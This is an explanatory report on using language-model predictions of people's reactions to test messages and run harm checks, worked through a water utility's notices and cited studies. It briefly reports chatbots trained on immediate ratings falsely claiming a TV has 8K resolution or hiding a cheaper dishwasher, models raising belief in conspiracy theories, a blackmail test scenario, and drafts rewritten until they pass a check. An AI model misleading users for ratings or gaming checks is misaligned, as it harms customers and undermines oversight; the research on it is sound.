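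The method provably gives the right effect under two conditions. First, the prediction must capture everything about the message that affects behaviour. If a model predicts a 1% click rate for both a question and a plain statement, but people click less on the question, adjusting the predictions cannot recover the difference. Second, the relationship between predictions and behaviour must stay the same in the new experiment.

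The researchers tried the method on 417 tests from the Upworthy archive, each comparing a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs, which would otherwise hide part of the relationship the method has to learn.

| | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
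|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Corrected with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Corrected with gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Corrected with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods combine many decision trees, so they can learn relationships that aren't straight lines. The uncorrected model got the direction of the effect right but understated its size, whereas models usually overstate effects. Halving the predictions would have been a reasonable correction for GPT-4 in survey experiments, but it would have made this model's predictions worse.

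Persson and colleagues write that the tree-based corrections close the gap, meaning that the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. But even the best correction recovered only about two-thirds of the effect, and the data are so noisy that the true shortfall could be anywhere from zero to most of the effect. The corrections had also learned from human clicks on other question headlines, and no such clicks would exist for an entirely new kind of message.

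Past experiments can show that the conditions fail, but they can't establish that the conditions hold for a new message. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026), the conditions become less plausible the more a new treatment differs from past ones, which is when a substitute for people would be most useful. Persson and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the cost of a small human pilot against the cost of a wrong decision. If the utility has tested the tone of ten earlier notices, it might risk relying on a corrected prediction for the eleventh. But it has no comparable experiments for its first notice threatening to cut off supply, and a mistake there would cost far more than a pilot.

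## Using predicted reactions as a check for harm

The water utility could also use predictions as a harm check. Before sending a message or taking an action, it would predict how recipients will react, and change its plans if the predicted reaction is bad. This is harder for a model than choosing between drafts, because most messages are harmless and the reactions that matter are unusual.

### From draft to decision

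A harm check could have four steps.

1. An employee or a model writes the draft. The utility records who will receive it and what will happen to them next, such as a higher bill in March.
2. A model predicts the reactions. The utility asks for the average, but also for the share of recipients who will feel severe distress, misunderstand the notice or make a bad decision because of it. It asks separately about groups such as customers in arrears.
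3. The utility compares the predictions with thresholds it set in advance, for example that no more than 1% of any group should feel severe distress.
4. If every prediction is below its threshold, the notice goes out. If one is slightly above and the cause is easy to find, the writer revises the draft and repeats the check. If one is far above, or if the predictions vary widely between runs, an employee decides.

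An action, such as restricting the supply of a customer who hasn't paid, can go through the same steps.

Allowing revisions can weaken the check. Suppose it misses one harmful draft in five, and a writer keeps rewording a harmful draft without making it any less harmful. If each version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

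A model can rewrite its own draft five times in seconds. The utility could allow one revision and then require an employee to decide.

### How many harmful drafts get through

Suppose a group of utilities writes 10,000 draft messages a year, and 100 of them would harm recipients. Its check catches 80% of the harmful drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900. The check therefore flags 80 + 990 = 1,070 drafts, of which only 7.5% are harmful, and misses 20 harmful ones.

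The check is right about 89.9% of the drafts. A check that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a check is useful here. This check still helps employees find more harmful drafts in the same amount of reading. If they have time to read 1,070 drafts, a random selection would contain about 11 harmful ones, while the flagged drafts contain 80.

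Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the check just described, and the other rows show hypothetical alternatives.

| Threshold | Harmful drafts caught | Harmless drafts flagged | Share of flagged drafts that are harmful | Harmful drafts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 2,970 | 3.1% | 5 |
| Middle | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 20 |
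| Lenient | 50 | 198 | 20.2% | 50 |

Which threshold is best depends on the cost of the harm. It is worth having an employee read a draft if

chance that the draft is harmful × chance that the employee notices × cost of the harm > cost of reading it.

With the middle threshold, 20 of the 8,930 drafts that pass are harmful, or 0.22%. Suppose reading a draft costs $5, a harmful notice costs $2,000, and employees always notice the problem. Reading a passed draft then prevents about $4.50 of harm on average, so the utilities can reasonably send those drafts unread. But if a harmful notice costs $20,000, reading a passed draft prevents about $45 of harm, so an employee should read every draft. The check then saves no reading, though employees can still use it to decide which drafts to read first.

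### Rare reactions, particular people and the size of the harm

Sorting drafts into harmful and harmless ones leaves open how the harm is spread among recipients. Suppose 1,000 people read a notice and rate their mood from 0 to 10. For 970 of them, mood improves by 0.2 points, perhaps because the notice ends a rumour about a larger increase. The other 30 feel 4 points worse. The average change is

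(970 × 0.2 − 30 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.07 points.

A model that predicted this average exactly would give the utility no reason to hold the notice back. The utility could look for severe reactions among simulated respondents, but a small panel may not contain any. Even if 3% of simulated people reacted severely, as in this example, a panel of 50 would include none of them 22% of the time. A larger panel solves that problem, but variance compression can remove the severe reactions from a panel of any size. The people who most need protection are often outliers, and Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, says in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that language models are not very good at reproducing outliers.

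The utility also needs to identify those 30 people. A prediction from a customer's digital twin that the customer will stay calm is weak evidence. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins don't yet replicate individuals' views. Staff may be better able to decide whom to phone before the notice arrives by using records of missed payments or of a medical need for water.

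A threshold, unlike a ranking, also requires predictions of the right size. If the utility stops any notice predicted to lower someone's mood by 2 points, a model that doubles every effect will cause it to stop notices that lower mood by only 1 point, which wastes employees' time. Underestimates are more dangerous, because a model that halves every effect would let through a notice that lowers someone's mood by 3.9 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated changes in belief when it simulated one of the climate experiments.

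### Picking out harmful messages

The *Nature* study by Ashokkumar and colleagues included a test close to a harm check, which examined whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley concludes that the model could help someone find the most effective of an existing set of harmful messages. This test is more relevant than a score from an automatic judge because it concerns a change in what people intend to do. But it covers an average effect on one stated intention, on a subject that people have written about extensively. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could find the notice that would badly frighten 30 customers.

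A social media company could have a model rank posts by likely harm to decide which ones fact-checkers should read first, and a propagandist could use the same ranking to decide which to promote. Bickley points out that GPT-4 may refuse to write an anti-vaccination message but still help a user choose one. He suggests that models may need protections against ranking, optimizing and targeting harmful persuasion, as well as writing it. Such protections are hard to design because users with good and bad purposes can ask for a ranking in exactly the same words.

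Newer models differ in what they refuse to write. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. Several leading models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. A model that refuses to argue for a conspiracy theory might still rank arguments someone else wrote.

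Costello and colleagues also found that participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. Participants also reported more trust in AI afterwards. A check that predicts only whether recipients will like or trust a message could therefore approve a misleading one. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief in these experiments, but a sender may never learn that a message needs correcting if the check approved it.

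### Listing harms before answering

A model can look for harms before it writes, instead of checking a finished draft. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms, work out the consequences of each and then write an answer that avoids them. For the utility's notice, one harm on the list might be that a customer who is behind on payments reads "we are reviewing all accounts" as a threat to cut off the supply. The model could then make clear that the review has nothing to do with unpaid bills.

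The researchers tried this both as a prompt and as training. For the training, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote example lists averaging 2.4 harms per request, and smaller open-weight models learned to produce similar lists. A further round of training rewarded answers that an automatic moderation system rated as low-risk. One of the tests, TRIDENT, has 2,652 requests that would breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine. The table shows how harmful the answers of one model, Qwen-3-8B, were on a scale from 1 to 5.

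| Method | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.12 |
| Prompt with a general safety instruction | 2.39 |
| Prompt to list harms first | 2.02 |
| Ordinary safety training | 1.62 |
| Safety training with lists of harms | 1.22 |

Listing specific harms worked better than a general instruction to be safe. The lists contributed less with training, as ordinary safety training achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement without them.

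None of these scores comes from people who received the answers. Three language models judged harmfulness on TRIDENT. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the training examples, and Kim and colleagues recommend that future tests use judges with no role in the training. The other main tests were a set of multiple-choice questions and a simulated company in which a model could take harmful actions such as blackmail. The fully trained models took no harmful actions in five runs of 100 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

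TRIDENT also differs from a harm check because all its requests are harmful, so a model could score perfectly by refusing every one. If a utility stopped every notice, the wording would harm nobody, but customers would get their higher bills without warning. Kim and colleagues did try a version of the training that penalized refusing safe requests.

A list of harms could still help an employee who reviews the notice, because judging whether each harm is plausible is easier than thinking of all of them unaided. But the list doesn't show how likely each harm is, and an employee who relies on it may overlook a harm that is missing from it.

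### Waiting for the consequences

A model can predict a recipient's first reaction correctly and still give the wrong advice, because people often react before they know how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this problem in shopping chatbots in *RLHS* (2025). Developers commonly train these chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation, when they can only guess whether they bought the right thing. A chatbot can raise its rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

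In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. The shopper judges the chatbot only after the simulation reveals whether the product meets the shopper's requirement. The training makes the chatbot more likely to behave in ways that earn good judgements. In this study, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback, so the training used no human ratings.

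Liang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots with 200 real people, randomly assigning each to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants had a product requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5 immediately, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

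| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible choice scored 1. The first ratings were almost equal even though one chatbot had served people much worse, so a harm check that correctly predicted those ratings would have missed the harm.

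Liang and colleagues therefore tested their method on real people's reactions, whereas Kim and colleagues relied on judges and benchmarks. But the purchases were imaginary, the study took participants about five minutes, and the results measure how well the chatbots served people, not how accurately a model predicts reactions. The researchers tested prediction accuracy separately in 10 shopping scenarios, each with 30 people who chose between two stores' chatbots. The simulated shopper preferred the same store as the majority in all 10 scenarios, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

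Ten matches out of ten is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still get all ten right in about one such test in 20. The score also leaves out the minority, which could be as many as 14 of the 30 people. Shoppers with the same requirement mostly agree about whether a television has 8K resolution, because that is a matter of fact. Customers are likely to differ much more over whether a notice is frightening.

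The utility can use this idea without training a model. It could ask for two predictions, one for the day the notice arrives and one for the day the first higher bill is due. The second prediction should use the actual amount of the bill, because Liang and colleagues' argument depends on simulating the outcome independently of what the message claims. If the notice calls the increase "modest" and the model has no other information, it may simulate a modest bill and a satisfied customer.

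Some harms produce no reaction. Liang and colleagues report that a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight told a shopper that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model also had them. The shopper got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain. A notice that leaves out a discount for low-income households would cause the same kind of harm. Even a perfect prediction of customers' reactions wouldn't reveal it, so the utility also needs someone to check the facts.

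### Whether a check makes things better

A check is easiest to justify when nobody would otherwise read the drafts. Predictions cost little, and employees can use a ranking to find the worst drafts even if the model misjudges how strong the reactions will be. Human reviewers can also misjudge reactions. When ordinary raters judge how people seeking support felt, they agree only modestly with those people's own accounts.

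But a check can also do harm by making employees less careful. In the example with 10,000 drafts, suppose employees used to read everything and stopped 90 of the 100 harmful drafts. Once the utilities introduce the check, employees read only what it flags. If they still catch nine in ten of the harmful drafts they read, they will stop 72 of the 80 that are flagged, and the number of harmful notices sent will rise from 10 to 28. The utilities will save a lot of reading, but nobody will notice the extra harm without looking for it. Employees may also grow careless with the flagged drafts, because more than 92% of them are false alarms.

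The misses may fall mostly on one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful drafts mainly hurt customers with disabilities. If a check catches 72 of the other 80 drafts but only 8 of these 20, it catches 80% overall but only 40% of the drafts that mainly hurt customers with disabilities. Those drafts make up 12 of the 20 misses. This risk is realistic because models have described life with impaired vision more as outsiders imagine it than as people with impaired vision describe it.

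A model that checks its own message may miss the same problem it missed when writing it. In Feroz and Kunst's study, the models that rewrote news headlines overestimated how well their rewrites would work. Checking with a different model should help. If two checks each miss 20 of 100 harmful drafts and their errors are independent, only about 4 drafts will get past both. But models from different developers often make similar errors, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

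### Proposed conditions of use

Political parties face a similar decision when they test campaign messages on simulated voters. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may use a simulated focus group, a small group discussion in which some or all participants are artificial. The rules depend on the purpose of the discussion, how serious a wrong result would be, and how closely the simulation is based on data about real voters.

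If the party wants to learn how people form and defend their views in conversation, Novelli and colleagues require a group of real people, whatever the stakes. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift from their assigned personas and leave out minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages or test them against possible events, it may use a simulation, under conditions that become stricter as the stakes rise. The last column of the table shows how their levels apply to the utility.

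| Stakes | What the simulation needs | What the utility could let a check decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Personas written in a prompt, or based on data | Which of ten drafts to develop further |
| Limited and fairly reversible | Personas based on data, or a simulation that people have helped correct | Whether an employee reads a routine reminder before it goes out |
| Errors that spread widely and cost a lot | Correction by people, and tests on real people before use | Nothing by itself, for example when the utility threatens to cut off the supply |

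Their main rule is that "simulation narrows options, but only human deliberation authorizes them". In their invented example, a party tests three messages on simulated swing voters, and message A does best despite some doubts about its credibility. Groups of real people then raise different doubts about A and respond more strongly to message B. The party chooses B, uses a simulation to find out how opponents might attack it, rewrites the part about cost and tests the new version on people. The utility could likewise use simulated customers to collect objections and real customers to settle the wording.

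The requirement for human involvement has better support than the rest of the scale. Novelli and colleagues derive their rules from principles of regulation and the known failures of simulations, and the example illustrates the rules but doesn't test them. Novelli and colleagues also rank personas based on data above personas written in a prompt, but in Peng and colleagues' tests, twins with full personal records were no more accurate than personas with 14 demographic facts. Fuller records also put more private information at risk, as Novelli and colleagues acknowledge.

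Novelli and colleagues aim several of their safeguards at the people who use the simulation. Someone who wants a particular answer can keep commissioning simulations until one gives it, which they call "results shopping". They propose that parties document how they built each simulation, have different teams commission and interpret it, and give somebody the power to demand a human focus group. High-stakes uses would also need an outside audit. They would ban parties from simulating an opponent's voters to design attacks, and from using simulations to discourage voting or refine disinformation. They concede that someone would have to enforce these bans.

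They also expect staff to lose skills they no longer practise, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. A party that has never run focus groups has fewer of these skills to lose and may gain from a cheap substitute. The utility could protect its employees' judgement by having them read a random sample of the drafts that pass the check. This would also show how many harmful drafts the check misses.

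### A study that would justify a check

Even if a model predicts opinions or persuasion well, a check based on its predictions may still miss harm. The check's central step is predicting a recipient's distress at a personal message, which researchers don't seem to have tested. To justify such a check, a study would need the following elements.

- **Fixed rules.** Before collecting any reactions, the researchers choose the model, the prompt, the thresholds and a definition of harm, such as a distress rating of at least 8 out of 10 or a decision that the recipient later regrets.
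- **Drafts from both sides of the threshold.** They take random samples of flagged and passed drafts of the kind the utility really sends. Without the passed drafts, they can't count the misses.
- **A comparison group.** They randomly assign consenting recipients to read either a draft or a neutral notice, because some people would be distressed that day anyway. They ask about reactions immediately and again after the consequences, and they have support ready for anyone who needs it.
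- **Separate results for vulnerable groups.** They recruit enough customers in arrears, older customers and customers with disabilities to report a miss rate for each.
- **Realistic alternatives.** They compare employees who use the check with employees who don't, and with a simple rule that flags words such as "debt" and "disconnect".

It is easy to use too few passed drafts. If none of n randomly chosen drafts is harmful, the true share of harmful drafts could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 drafts that is 1%, the same as the share before any check in the invented example. If the check had actually cut the share to 0.22%, the researchers would need about 2,000 passed drafts to show convincingly that it was below 0.5%.

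Each draft also needs many readers. Suppose 2% of people report severe distress after a neutral notice and 5% do after a harmful one. Researchers would need about 600 readers for the draft and 600 for the neutral notice to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 600 readers each, 2,000 drafts would require 1.2 million people. Combining predictions with human responses, as van Loon and Kanopka describe, can reduce the number of readers needed, but the reduction would be small if the model predicts rare reactions poorly.

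A cheaper study could start by running the check on several thousand letters the utility has already sent and comparing its flags with complaints, phone calls and missed payments in the weeks that followed. The letters were probably never public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the outcomes in training. These records leave out customers who were upset and told nobody, and the worst drafts may never have been sent, so the researchers would still need to survey readers about a smaller set of drafts. Several utilities could share the cost.

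The utility should decide in advance what result would be good enough. It might require that the check catch at least 70% of harmful drafts for every group in the study, and that employees stop more harmful drafts with it than without it. A pass would apply only to the model tested and the kinds of message in the study, so success with payment reminders wouldn't justify using the check on disconnection notices. When the developer replaces the model, the utility can at least repeat the part of the study that uses old letters, which requires only a new set of predictions.
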